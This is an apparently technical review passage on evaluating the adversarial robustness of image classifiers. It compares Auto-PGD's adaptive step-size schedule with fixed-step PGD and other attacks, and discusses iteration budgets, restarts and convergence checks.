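The constants change with the norm. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein designed a separate Auto-PGD for L1 attacks, in which each step changes only some of the pixel values. The first step changes 20% of them. At each checkpoint, the attack counts the values that differ between the best image so far and the original, then divides by 1.5 to set how many values each step changes until the next checkpoint.

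| | L-infinity and L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| First step size | 2ε | ε |
| Interval between checkpoints | 0.22N, falling to 0.06N | 0.04N |
| Reduction in η | Halve | Divide by 1.5 |
| Lowest η | No set limit | ε/10 |
| Can η increase again? | No | Yes, back to ε |
| Momentum weight | 0.75 | No momentum |

The L1 attack sets η from the number of changed values. If that number has fallen by more than 5% since the last checkpoint, the attack resets η to its maximum, ε, and returns to the best point. Otherwise it reduces η. Croce and Hein reason that steps that change fewer values can reach parts of the ball that earlier steps missed, so large steps become useful again. The L-infinity attack instead returns to the best point when it reduces its step size.

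### Differences between the paper and the code

Croce and Hein released code for Auto-PGD, and Torchattacks contains a version adapted from it. The two programs match each other but differ from the paper on the points below.

The paper and the code differ most in how they round. The paper adds up the fractions, then rounds each checkpoint up to a whole iteration. The code first rounds the initial interval, the reduction and the minimum interval down to whole numbers, but never below 1, and then adds up the intervals.

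| N | Checkpoints in the paper | Checkpoints in the code | Smallest η in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, then every iteration | ε/128 |
| 25 | 6, 11, 15, 18, 20, 22, 24, 25 | 5, 9, 12, 14, then every iteration | ε/8192 |
| 50 | 11, 21, 29, 35, 40, 44, 47, 50 | 11, 21, 30, 38, 45 | ε/16 |
| 100 | 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93, 99 | The same | ε/128 |

At N = 100, which AutoAttack uses, the rounding makes no difference. At N = 50 the code shortens each interval by 1 iteration instead of 1.5, so the intervals stay long and only five checkpoints fit into the run. At N = 25 the rounding instead makes the intervals shrink faster, until the code reaches a checkpoint after every iteration. It then halves η almost every time the loss fails to rise. Comparing several small values of N therefore also means comparing quite different schedules.

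The timing of the halving differs by one step between the paper's pseudocode and the code. In the pseudocode, the attack computes the next image before it tests the conditions, and a halving then overwrites that image with the best point. The code tests first, so it doesn't waste a step. This matters most at the last checkpoint of a 100-step run, where the pseudocode's eighth halving comes after the final step and the smallest step taken is ε/64, while the code still takes one last step of ε/128.

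The code also applies the conditions slightly differently:

- It halves η when exactly 75% of the updates raised the loss, while the paper requires fewer than 75%. At N = 100 this matters only at iteration 57, where the code needs 13 increases out of 16 instead of 12.
- It never applies condition 2 at the first checkpoint, although the paper allows it. The difference arises only if the loss drops at the start and then climbs for most of the interval without passing its starting value.
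- After a return, the paper counts the jump to the best point as an update, and normally as an increase. The code counts only real steps, but compares the first of them with the loss of the image that the run has just abandoned.

The code also seems to contain a small indexing error. To decide whether the first step raised the loss, it should compare the loss after that step with the loss at the starting image, but it compares it with the last entry in the list of losses, which is still zero. Cross-entropy is positive, so the first step counts as an increase even if the loss fell. DLR is positive only on misclassified images, so the first step usually doesn't count, even if the loss rose. Over 22 updates, one wrong count seldom changes the decision.

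The pseudocode also leaves the starting image open, since it takes x₀ as an input. The code always starts from a randomly perturbed image, even when the evaluator asks for a single run. For L-infinity attacks, it draws every pixel's change at random, then scales the changes so that the largest is exactly ε. For L2 attacks, it moves a distance ε in a random direction. Torchattacks fixes the random seed at 0 by default, so repeating an attack with the same settings reuses the same starting points. ACG instead starts its first run at the centre of each pixel's allowed range, which makes that run deterministic.

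For L2 attacks, the code also replaces the exact projection with a simpler one that shrinks the change to length ε and then clips the pixels to the range 0 to 1. The resulting image is always allowed but may not be the nearest allowed one. Croce and Hein showed that the same shortcut weakens L1 attacks, but they expect the limits on pixel values to matter less for L2, where the usual radius is much smaller.

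These details matter more with Torchattacks' default settings, which run Auto-PGD for only ten iterations. The first checkpoint then comes after two steps, and the code keeps η at 2ε only if it counts both steps as increasing the loss. With DLR, the indexing error prevents this unless the model misclassifies the image after the first step, so the exploration phase lasts only two iterations on all other images. Setting N to 100 restores the schedule that Croce and Hein describe.

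## Whether Auto-PGD beats a well-chosen fixed step

On most adversarially trained networks, Auto-PGD leaves robust accuracy a few tenths of a point lower than the best fixed step size does. The gain is small, but it requires no search for a step size. On some models with gradient masking, a fixed step size beats Auto-PGD by several points, and a 2025 paper reports even larger gaps on ordinary models.

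### The original comparisons

Croce and Hein first compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on two networks by Mądry and colleagues and two trained with TRADES, one of each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, and Auto-PGD with six budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. On 1,000 test images per network, Auto-PGD reached a higher average cross-entropy than every fixed step size at every budget. They write in the paper's text that Auto-PGD also always left the lowest robust accuracy, but in the caption of the plot of these results they write "almost always".

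Their second comparison covered the 43 models from the step-size sweep and gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. They ran six versions of fixed-step PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum.

| Loss | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six | Mean robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Mean, best single fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
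| Margin | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

The first column is a hard test for Auto-PGD because it shows the best of the six versions for each model, chosen after running all six, which takes six times the compute. The last column uses one setting for every model, a step of ε/4 with momentum.

The cross-entropy count of 32 includes two ties, both on models by Atzmon and colleagues. Half of the 30 wins were by less than 0.3 points, and only three were by more than one point.

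The means overstate the typical gain from Auto-PGD. With cross-entropy, the mean difference between Auto-PGD and the single fixed setting is 0.84 points, but the median is 0.25. Seven models account for three quarters of the total difference, and AutoAttack cut the published robust accuracy of all seven by more than 20 points. An evaluator with an ordinary adversarially trained network should therefore expect a gain nearer the median.

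Auto-PGD looks better when compute is taken into account. Croce and Hein also ran it just once per image, for 100 steps. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, this did about as well as five runs, or 500 steps in total, with the best single fixed setting. Robust accuracy was between 0.41 points lower and 0.23 points higher with the single Auto-PGD run, and the average difference was close to zero.

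For L2 attacks, the test covered only six models. Auto-PGD did best on four of them with cross-entropy, five with the margin loss and four with DLR.

### Models on which a constant 2ε wins

With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD lost to one of the fixed settings on 11 models. On five of them, the gap was less than 0.1 points. On the other six, plain PGD with a constant step of 2ε won by 2.2 to 6.8 points. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of the five models on which 2ε clearly beat the smaller steps.

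| Model | 2ε, plain, cross-entropy | 2ε, momentum, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 2ε, plain, DLR | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 57.31 | 61.15 | 62.03 | 46.57 | 48.96 |
| Zhang and Xu | 62.52 | 68.88 | 69.36 | 46.72 | 49.40 |
| Kim and Wang | 51.29 | 54.17 | 54.80 | 48.09 | 48.41 |
| Wang and Zhang, first | 54.96 | 56.89 | 57.19 | 38.23 | 40.33 |
| Wang and Zhang, second | 61.03 | 67.71 | 67.77 | 35.15 | 36.58 |

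Croce and Hein again credit the informed random search that such long steps produce. Auto-PGD starts with the same long steps but will probably halve them at its first checkpoint, because a run with steps this long seldom raises the loss often enough to prevent this.

Momentum probably matters more than the halving, though. Adding momentum to the constant 2ε step accounts for about 90% of the gap between the first column and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD uses the same momentum, which damps its long jumps even before the halving shortens them. Running Auto-PGD without momentum on these models would test this explanation.

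The sixth model, an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues, doesn't fit the explanation. The long step had a negligible lead over the other fixed versions, with all six leaving between 20.2% and 20.6% robust accuracy, yet Auto-PGD still did worse, leaving 23.8%. With the margin loss or DLR, every version reduced accuracy to zero.

Changing the loss strengthens the attack more than changing the step size on the five models in the table. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered robust accuracy by 6 to 31 points, while keeping cross-entropy and using a constant step of 2ε would have lowered it by 2 to 7. With DLR, the constant step still lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD's adaptive step, but by no more than 2.7 points.

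### A later test on 29 models

Xie and colleagues ran PGD and Auto-PGD for 100 steps on 29 leading models from RobustBench. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD left lower robust accuracy on 26 of them, tied on two and did worse on one. Its average advantage was 0.18 points and its largest was 0.41. The average was 0.30 points on ImageNet and 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The ImageNet advantage mostly disappears with the margin loss, where the gap was only 0.01 to 0.07 points on nine of the 11 models. The choice of loss again mattered more. Xie and colleagues also tried a probability margin loss, which subtracts the probability of the correct class from that of the most probable wrong class. On ImageNet, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.22 points compared with the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the ordinary margin loss.

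Fixed-step PGD did better than Auto-PGD with one loss, MIFPE, which is designed to limit floating-point errors. With MIFPE, PGD was stronger on 17 of the 29 models, including all ten CIFAR-10 models. Most of the differences were small, but one reached 1.47 points. Auto-PGD decides when to halve its step by comparing loss values from different iterations, so it may depend on how a loss is scaled in a way that fixed-step PGD does not. This is only a guess, but it is a reason to keep a fixed-step run when trying an unusual loss.

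### A 2025 claim that fixed steps are stronger

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, reported that fixed-step PGD is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD. Their main proposal is to stop a run once it enters a cycle, which saves time without changing the result. They compared PGD with Auto-PGD on seven CIFAR models at ε = 8/255, using cross-entropy and up to 500 steps per image. PGD started from the original image with η = ε/4, and Auto-PGD used AutoAttack's code with five restarts. A third attack, shown in the last column, jumped to a new random start whenever PGD entered a cycle.

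| Model | Auto-PGD | PGD, ε/4 | PGD with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 56.48 | 45.02 | 45.03 |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 38.46 | 38.93 | 38.68 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.41 | 48.19 | 47.85 |
| Improving_trades, CIFAR-100 | 51.01 | 40.30 | 40.33 |
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 69.35 | 62.02 | 61.92 |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 70.09 | 59.05 | 58.78 |
| R18_ddpm, CIFAR-10 | 58.38 | 59.61 | 59.34 |

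PGD reduced robust accuracy further on five of the seven models. On four of these five, the gap was between 7 and 11 points, much larger than in either earlier comparison.

At least some of the Auto-PGD figures are almost certainly wrong. On Carmon's network, Croce and Hein measured 61.47% accuracy with five restarts of Auto-PGD and 61.74% with a single run. Doldo and colleagues report 69.35%, a difference of nearly 800 images. The two papers' figures for fixed-step PGD are close, at 61.86% and 62.02%, so whatever went wrong affected only Auto-PGD.

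PGD's narrow win on WRN-70-16 doesn't hold up either. Single 100-step runs of Auto-PGD left 48.14% accuracy in tests by Xie and colleagues and 48.12% in tests by Al-Najjar and Jelasity. Both figures are lower than the 48.41% that Doldo and colleagues report for Auto-PGD with five times as many steps, and slightly lower than the 48.19% for fixed-step PGD.

Improving_edm and Improving_trades appear to be two classifiers by Bai and colleagues that combine an ordinary network with a robust one. Their accuracies on unaltered images match to within 0.02 points. Yamamura and colleagues attacked Bai's models using Auto-PGD with DLR and measured 40.78% and 37.82%. A different loss could explain the gap between these figures and 56.48% and 51.01%, but Doldo and colleagues say that switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR changed their results only marginally.

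### Possible causes of the discrepancy

The type of model doesn't explain the four large gaps. They occur on a convolutional network, a vision transformer (XCiT) and the two combined classifiers, but the same transformer design shows no such gap on CIFAR-100. Auto-PGD doesn't generally fail on combined classifiers either. On a CIFAR-10 model of the same kind, also by Bai and colleagues, Xie and colleagues measured 74.59% with Auto-PGD and 74.96% with PGD, both using cross-entropy.

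A preprocessing error, such as feeding the network pixels on the wrong scale, would normally have distorted the PGD results too. A wrong radius or a bug in the Auto-PGD code should have weakened the attack on all seven models, unless the settings differed between models.

A misprint is also unlikely. Doldo and colleagues list 3,467,500 Auto-PGD iterations for the images on which Carmon's network withstood the attack. That is exactly 500 iterations for each of 6,935 images, which matches the 69.35% figure. They can't have swapped rows either, because none of the seven Auto-PGD figures is close to 61.5%.

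The figures could be percentages of the images the model classified correctly before the attack, instead of all test images. Correcting for this would lower 69.35% to 62.2% for Carmon and 51.01% to 40.9% for Improving_trades, both close to the PGD figures. But it would leave Improving_edm at 48.1% and the CIFAR-10 transformer at 64.3%, still 3 and 5 points too high, and it would make the other three figures implausibly low.

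On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was about ten points higher under a single step than under 20-step PGD. The gaps of 7 to 11 points are therefore consistent with Auto-PGD runs that made almost no progress after their first step. Nothing in the paper by Doldo and colleagues confirms this explanation, and its conference page links to no code that could be used to check it. The four figures are poor evidence against Auto-PGD until someone reproduces them.

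Doldo and colleagues also object that the 2020 comparison was unfair because, if a fixed-step run enters a cycle before its 100 iterations are over, the remaining iterations are wasted and would be better used from a new starting point. The objection is reasonable, but their results suggest that the effect is small. Jumping to a new starting point lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with a single run of up to 500 steps, and on two models it made no useful difference.

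On Carmon's network, the only model in both comparisons, PGD with jumps left 61.92% robust accuracy. The baseline of five 100-step runs, which supposedly wastes iterations by cycling, left 61.86%, and Auto-PGD left 61.47%. Few runs on this network can have wasted many of their 100 iterations, because half of the unsuccessful runs took more than 442 iterations to reach a cycle. Runs on other models cycle much sooner, so repeating the 43-model comparison with jumps would still be worthwhile.

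### Retuning the checkpoints

Retuning the checkpoints in ReACG made little difference by itself, but the full attack beat Auto-PGD and ACG on most of the models tested. Yamamura and colleagues tested 30 models, giving each attack a single 100-step run from the original image. ReACG produced the lowest robust accuracy on 25 models with the margin loss and 28 with DLR.

Most of that advantage over Auto-PGD comes from the search direction. The table averages their DLR results on the three ImageNet models where they tested each change separately.

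| Attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 60.83% |
| ACG | 59.81% |
| ACG with the new checkpoints | 59.67% |
| ReACG (new checkpoints and modified direction) | 59.53% |

Replacing Auto-PGD's direction and momentum with conjugate gradients lowered robust accuracy by about one percentage point. The new checkpoints then lowered it by another 0.13 points, or about seven of the 5,000 images.

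Auto-PGD was still the stronger attack on two of Bai's combined classifiers, where robust accuracy was up to 0.9 percentage points higher under ReACG. Even on those two, ReACG found adversarial examples for some images on which Auto-PGD failed, so running both attacks would tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Schedules that ignore the loss

Other attacks have done well with step sizes that follow a fixed curve regardless of the loss. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that left lower robust accuracy than existing methods on all of the nearly 50 defended models tested, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. In the experiments that led to its design, each run lowered the step from ε towards zero along a cosine curve over 30 iterations.

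Its speed comes mainly from two other ideas. Before each run, a few steps of size ε push the class scores in a chosen direction to vary the starting point. The directions are random until the first restart, after which the attack favours those that have already produced adversarial examples on the same model. Liu and colleagues had found that the successful directions differ systematically between models. On some models, starting by raising the correct class's score even helped, which they suspect is a sign of gradient masking.

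At each restart, the attack also ranks the remaining images by loss, drops an increasing share of the most difficult ones (those with the lowest loss) and gives the rest more iterations. Dropped images count as robust, so the result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. Because the attack combines these changes, the overall result can't show whether the cosine schedule is better than Auto-PGD's.

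The Probability Margin Attack of Xie and colleagues allows a closer comparison. It takes 25 steps on one of the two terms of the probability margin loss, then 75 on the full loss. In each stage, the step size falls from 2ε to almost zero along a cosine curve. The attack uses no momentum and never checks whether the loss is rising. On all 29 models, robust accuracy was 0.42 to 0.79 points lower after a single 100-step run than after Auto-PGD with the full loss.

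A schedule can evidently work well without adapting to the loss. But the comparison can't show that the cosine schedule itself is better, because the first stage also uses a different loss. Running Auto-PGD with the same two-stage loss would separate the two effects.

### Changing the loss within Auto-PGD

The hybrid attack by Al-Najjar and Jelasity takes its first gradient from cross-entropy and then runs Auto-PGD with DLR. It beat DLR alone throughout. The reverse order, which they tested on eight networks, was weaker than the original hybrid, and they conclude that cross-entropy is the better loss for the first step.

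Their figures don't support that conclusion. On all eight networks, robust accuracy was 0.33 to 1.05 points lower when the attack started with DLR and continued with cross-entropy than when it used cross-entropy throughout. Mixing the losses helped in either order. It is hard to see why one gradient in a 100-step run should matter more than the choice between Auto-PGD and a fixed step, so the result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

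A second version of the hybrid adds a few early steps that push the image away from its tenth most probable class. Robust accuracy under this version was only 0.01 to 0.70 points higher than under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. On the eight networks where both attacks ran without extra restarts, Auto-PGD took five to eight times as long.

The hybrid is therefore most useful to an evaluator who lacks the compute to run the targeted attack. When the targeted attack is run anyway, the choice of untargeted attack hardly matters. Using the second hybrid instead of Auto-PGD on the DLR loss changed the combined robust accuracy by −0.03 to +0.08 points.

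## Setting the number of iterations and restarts

Most of the comparisons between Auto-PGD and fixed steps used 100 iterations for each attack, and some added restarts. An evaluator with more compute can increase the number of iterations, restarts or test images, and one with less has to choose which of these to reduce.

### Counting the cost

At each iteration, PGD runs the model forwards to compute the loss and backwards to compute the gradient. The number of gradient computations in a whole evaluation is

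images × iterations × runs × gradients per iteration

and the number of passes through the model is twice that. (Papers that report "five restarts" usually mean five runs in total.) The table shows the number of gradients for a single run on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Iterations | Every image runs to the end | Stopping at success | 20 gradients per iteration, no stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
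| 20 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 4 million |
| 100 | 1 million | 630,000 | 20 million |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 6.03 million | 200 million |

The third column assumes that the model classifies 90% of the images correctly before the attack and 60% after it, and that a successful attack takes ten iterations on average. Nearly all the computation then goes into the 6,000 images that the model still classifies correctly. Stopping early therefore saves at most 40% here, and less on a more robust model. It saves time only if the code removes finished images from the batch.

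*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports that five 40-step runs on its CIFAR-10 network took 30 minutes on four Titan Xp graphics cards. That is at most 2 million gradients in two card-hours. At the same rate, one card needs an hour for 100 iterations, ten hours for 1,000, and more than eight days for 1,000 iterations with 20 gradients each. Current cards are much faster, but the ratios between these times stay the same.

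Two attacks with the same number of iterations N can require different amounts of computation. Croce and Hein note that FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus three forward passes at the end of each run. Counting passes instead of iterations avoids this problem. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for gradient attacks, wraps the model in code that counts forward and backward passes for each image and stops the attack when their total exceeds a set limit.

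Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted passes for AutoAttack on 30 models. For L-infinity attacks, the average per image ranged from 183 on a model with no robust accuracy to 6,691 on one with 67.8%. The low average is close to the 200 passes of a single 100-step Auto-PGD run, which suggests that AutoAttack drops images between its attacks but not during them. The high average implies that each surviving image takes nearly 10,000 passes. Only about 2,000 of these come from the two Auto-PGD attacks, which run 100 iterations on cross-entropy and 900 on targeted DLR.

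### Randomized models

Some defences add noise or a random transformation at every prediction, so the gradient varies even when the image stays the same. The attack can average several gradients at each iteration, commonly 20. Averaging 20 gradients reduces the random error by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20) but takes 20 times as much computation.

Randomness also makes it harder to tell when the attack has succeeded. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) warns that a series of attacks on one image can lower accuracy by chance alone. If a model classifies an image correctly 99% of the time, an attack that checks the prediction at each of 100 iterations has a 63% chance of finding at least one error, even if it never changes the image. With 1,000 iterations, an error is almost certain.

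If an attack on a randomized model stops at the first wrong prediction, extra iterations and restarts can push the measured accuracy below the true figure, which cannot happen with a deterministic model. An evaluator can avoid this error by testing the candidate image on fresh random draws and recording how often the model misclassifies it.

### One long run or several short ones

More iterations help on images where the loss is still rising when the attack stops. If the attack has instead converged to a poor local maximum, a restart helps, but only if the attack starts from a random point.

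If each run has an independent probability q of fooling the model on a given image, R runs all fail with probability (1 − q)ᴿ. For an image with q = 10%, ten runs all fail 35% of the time. With q = 1%, ten runs all fail 90% of the time, but 1,000 runs almost never all fail. Robust accuracy can therefore seem to level off after 10 or 20 restarts even though many more would still lower it.

Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, compared the two options on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, using a fixed step size:

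| Attack | Iterations per surviving image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, one run | 20 | 47.04% |
| 100 steps, one run | 100 | 45.29% |
| 20 steps, ten runs | 200 | 45.21% |

The ten short runs took twice as much computation as the single long one and fooled the model on only eight more images out of 10,000, so the long run was the better use of it.

Restarts seem to matter more on MNIST. Chiang and colleagues found that increasing a single run from 100 to 500 steps lowered robust accuracy only from 92.52% to 91.91%. Mądry and colleagues found that twenty 40-step runs lowered it 1.4 points further than one 100-step run, though the twenty runs used eight times as many steps in total. The two groups may have attacked different versions of the network, as their 100-step figures differ by 0.7 points.

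A very large number of restarts can lower measured accuracy much further than a single run. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, report that 100 steps without restarts lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images and measured 52.9%. Some of the drop could come from the choice of images, since a random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but most of it probably comes from the stronger attack. That attack used up to 100,000 iterations per image, a thousand times as many as the single run.

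Other models show no such drop. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) found an insignificant difference between 100 and 1,000 restarts on every dataset it tested, and concluded from this that its models do not mask their gradients. That inference is weak, because restarts also help little against a model whose gradients are zero almost everywhere.

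Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack improved the result most per added pass, averaged over 17 models. For L-infinity attacks, restarts received 45% of the passes when the total was 4,000 per image and 73% when it was 12,000. The algorithm could extend any run to 500 steps, but it stopped extending the first runs of an Auto-PGD variant at 350 and added runs from new starting points instead. These attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, so 350 steps may not be the right length for PGD at a fixed radius. It still makes sense to make one run long enough before adding restarts.

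### The tuning tables by Carmon and colleagues

Carmon and colleagues tuned PGD against their own network at ε = 8/255. They tried three step sizes and three run lengths, with five runs each. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Steps | η = 0.005 (0.16ε) | η = 0.01 (0.32ε) | η = 0.02 (0.64ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| 40 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| 60 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.8 |

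The smallest step size gains most from longer runs. It trails the middle one by 0.5 points at 20 steps but by only 0.1 at 60, so an evaluator who tuned η on short runs would underrate small steps. With the largest step size, accuracy rises slightly between 20 and 40 steps. This can't happen if both runs start from the same points, so Carmon and colleagues presumably drew new starting points for each run. They report a variation of about 0.05 points between repeats of the same attack, and rounding could account for the rest of the rise.

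They then fixed η at 0.01 and the run length at 40 steps, and varied the number of runs:

| Runs | 2 | 4 to 6 | 8 to 12 | 14 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 62.7% | 62.5% | 62.4% | 62.3% |

Two runs of 40 steps lowered accuracy more than five runs of 20, with fewer steps in total. Going from 2 runs to 20 took ten times the compute and lowered accuracy by only another 0.4 points, to 62.3%. Longer runs would probably have used that compute better. The fixed-step attacks by Croce and Hein and by Doldo and colleagues used longer runs and lowered accuracy to about 62.0% or slightly less, with at most 500 iterations per image instead of 800. But the three groups used different code and step sizes, so run length may not explain the whole difference.

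Carmon and colleagues settled on five runs of 40 steps with η = 0.01 and applied the same attack to other networks. On the TRADES network, it left 55.4% robust accuracy, lower than the 55.8% and 56.6% left by two common 20-step attacks. On the network by Hendrycks and colleagues, it left 57.7%, slightly more than the 57.4% listed for one of the 20-step attacks, so an attack tuned on one model can be less effective on another than an attack that needs much less computation.

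### Random step sizes

Chiang and colleagues proposed WITCHcraft as a cheaper alternative to restarts. It draws a separate step size for every pixel at every iteration, uniformly between 0 and 2a:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + τ ⊙ sign(gₜ) )

Here τ contains the random step sizes and ⊙ is pixel-wise multiplication. The average step is a, so the expected reach is the same as for PGD with η = a. Each iteration still needs only one gradient.

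| Network and steps | Fixed step | Random steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST, 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

In Chiang and colleagues' table, the advantage of random steps on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 1.12 points at 20 iterations to 0.09 at 100. This contradicts their caption for a plot averaging eight trials, where they write that the margin widens as the number of steps grows. On MNIST, the advantage is steadier, and 100 random steps beat 500 fixed ones.

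The fixed-step baseline used Mądry and colleagues' step size, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that tuning it strengthens PGD. They varied the average step size in 40-step attacks on both networks. In their talk slides, Chiang and colleagues (2020) plot the CIFAR-10 results on an axis that runs only from 45.3% to 45.8%, so much of the 1.12-point gain at 20 steps would probably disappear with somewhat longer runs. On MNIST, random steps of every average size they tried beat every fixed step size.

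Chiang and colleagues attribute the gain to wider exploration, and a short calculation supports them. When a pixel keeps jumping over a peak in the loss with a fixed step a, its squared distance from the peak averages a²/3 over all possible offsets. With random steps, the average settles at 2a²/3. Random steps make the pixel settle less precisely, so any benefit must come from escaping cycles and poor peaks.

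### Why one value of N can mislead

WITCHcraft looks like a substantial improvement at 20 steps on CIFAR-10 but a negligible one at 100 steps. The ranking of two attacks can even reverse, as it does for ACG and ReACG between N = 200 and N = 400 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, Yamamura and colleagues found that ReACG stayed ahead at every N from 50 to 1,000.

Someone planning 1,000-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 model would choose the weaker of the two attacks if they relied on the 30-model comparison at N = 100. Adding restarts did not change their ranking, so more runs of the same length would not have revealed the problem. A new attack needs a comparison at the N its users will run, and preferably also at an N several times larger.

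### Cutting the evaluation to save compute

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a new final layer that classifies an image by its distance from class centres. To test it on a single graphics card, Wang reduced the Auto-PGD attacks from 100 steps to 40, left out FAB, and used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Using fewer steps and images cuts the maximum number of gradients for each Auto-PGD attack from 1 million to 100,000.

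Wang gives two reasons for using fewer steps: the attack often succeeds early on vulnerable images, and more steps rarely help on the others. Both reasons are plausible for most images, but the reported accuracy depends on the borderline ones, and Wang concedes that the shorter attack misses some of these. Wang estimates that the reported accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

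A 40-step Auto-PGD run also differs from the first 40 steps of a 100-step run. By the rounding rule in Croce and Hein's code, its first checkpoint comes after 8 steps instead of 22, so the attack explores with steps of 2ε for much less time. In the full AutoAttack, cutting to 40 steps would save only about 1,200 of the nearly 10,000 passes for each surviving image, because FAB and Square Attack use most of them.

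Wang argues that the cuts do not affect comparisons because every model faced the same settings, but this assumes that fewer steps weaken the attack equally on every model. That may not hold for models with the new layer, which makes discrete choices that give misleading gradients. Wang therefore attacks it through two substitute models, and such an attack may need more steps than a direct one. The 0.5-point estimate can't be used to check this because the leaderboard has no entries for the modified models. The claimed gains on CIFAR range from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so a half-point bias could account for the smallest but not the largest.

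Testing fewer images probably adds more error than the shorter runs do. At 70% robust accuracy, a random 2,500 of the 10,000 test images give a standard error of 0.8 points. The effect is visible in one CIFAR-100 network's accuracy without any attack, which Wang reports as 73.6% on a quarter of the test set and Yamamura and colleagues measured as 75.22% on the full set. Comparing two models on the same images removes much of this error, but a gain of 0.4 points on 2,500 images is a net difference of just ten images.

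Such small samples are common. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points.

The measurements below show how much measured robust accuracy can rise when attacks are shortened, though none of them tests Wang's exact cut. The last three rows come from Scionis and colleagues, who ran their attack ensembles on the same 30 models for each norm.

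| Cut | Rise in robust accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| PGD, 100 to 20 steps, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network | 1.75 |
| Random steps, 100 to 20, same network | 0.72 |
| PGD, 500 to 100 steps, MNIST | 0.61 |
| PGD with five runs, 60 to 20 steps, Carmon's network | 0.4 at η = 0.01, 0.8 at η = 0.005 |
| 12,000 to 4,000 passes, L-infinity | 0.1 on average, 0.6 at most |
| 12,000 to 4,000 passes, L2 | 0.3 on average, 1.5 at most |
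| 12,000 to 4,000 passes, L1 | 1.2 on average, 3.2 at most |

Wang's 0.5 points is in line with these figures. For L-infinity attacks, most of the loss seems to come from very short runs, but L1 attacks still gain noticeably from thousands of extra passes.

If the evaluation has to use less compute, it is usually better to attack fewer images than to run fewer steps. A random sample of images is as likely to make the model look less robust as more robust, and the evaluator can calculate the likely error. Running fewer steps always makes the model look more robust, by an unknown amount.

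An evaluator can also run fewer iterations on the images least likely to be misclassified. Liu and colleagues attacked five models for 2,000 iterations and tracked the loss ranking of the images that were eventually misclassified. These images were typically in the top 60% by iteration 100, and later in the top 5% or higher. Their attack therefore loses few successes when it drops the lowest-ranked images.

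Evaluators can save further compute when comparing a new defence with an established one, as Scionis and colleagues describe. If an attack that uses little compute already leaves the new model with lower robust accuracy than the old model had under a full attack, the evaluator can reject the new model at once, because more compute can only widen the gap. If the new model has higher robust accuracy, it still needs the full attack.

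## Telling whether the attack has converged

Shortening an attack is safe only if the skipped iterations would have found no more adversarial examples. A single run has converged when more iterations would not change its outcome. A robust accuracy figure has converged when neither more iterations nor other sensible settings would lower it. The checks below can show that an attack is too weak, but they cannot prove that it is strong enough.

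### The basic tests

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of iterations, on at least a few images, and checking that the curve levels off. With a fixed step size, one long run gives the whole curve if the code records the iteration at which the model first misclassifies each image. The evaluator then doubles the number of iterations to confirm that the attack doesn't succeed on any more images, and tries other step sizes.

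An iterative attack should also beat a single step of size ε. If it doesn't, it is probably faulty. Rajhans and Khawarey's attack had this problem, as its ten steps could not reach the edge of the ε-ball. In such cases, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss for one image and trying a smaller step unless the loss improves on most iterations.

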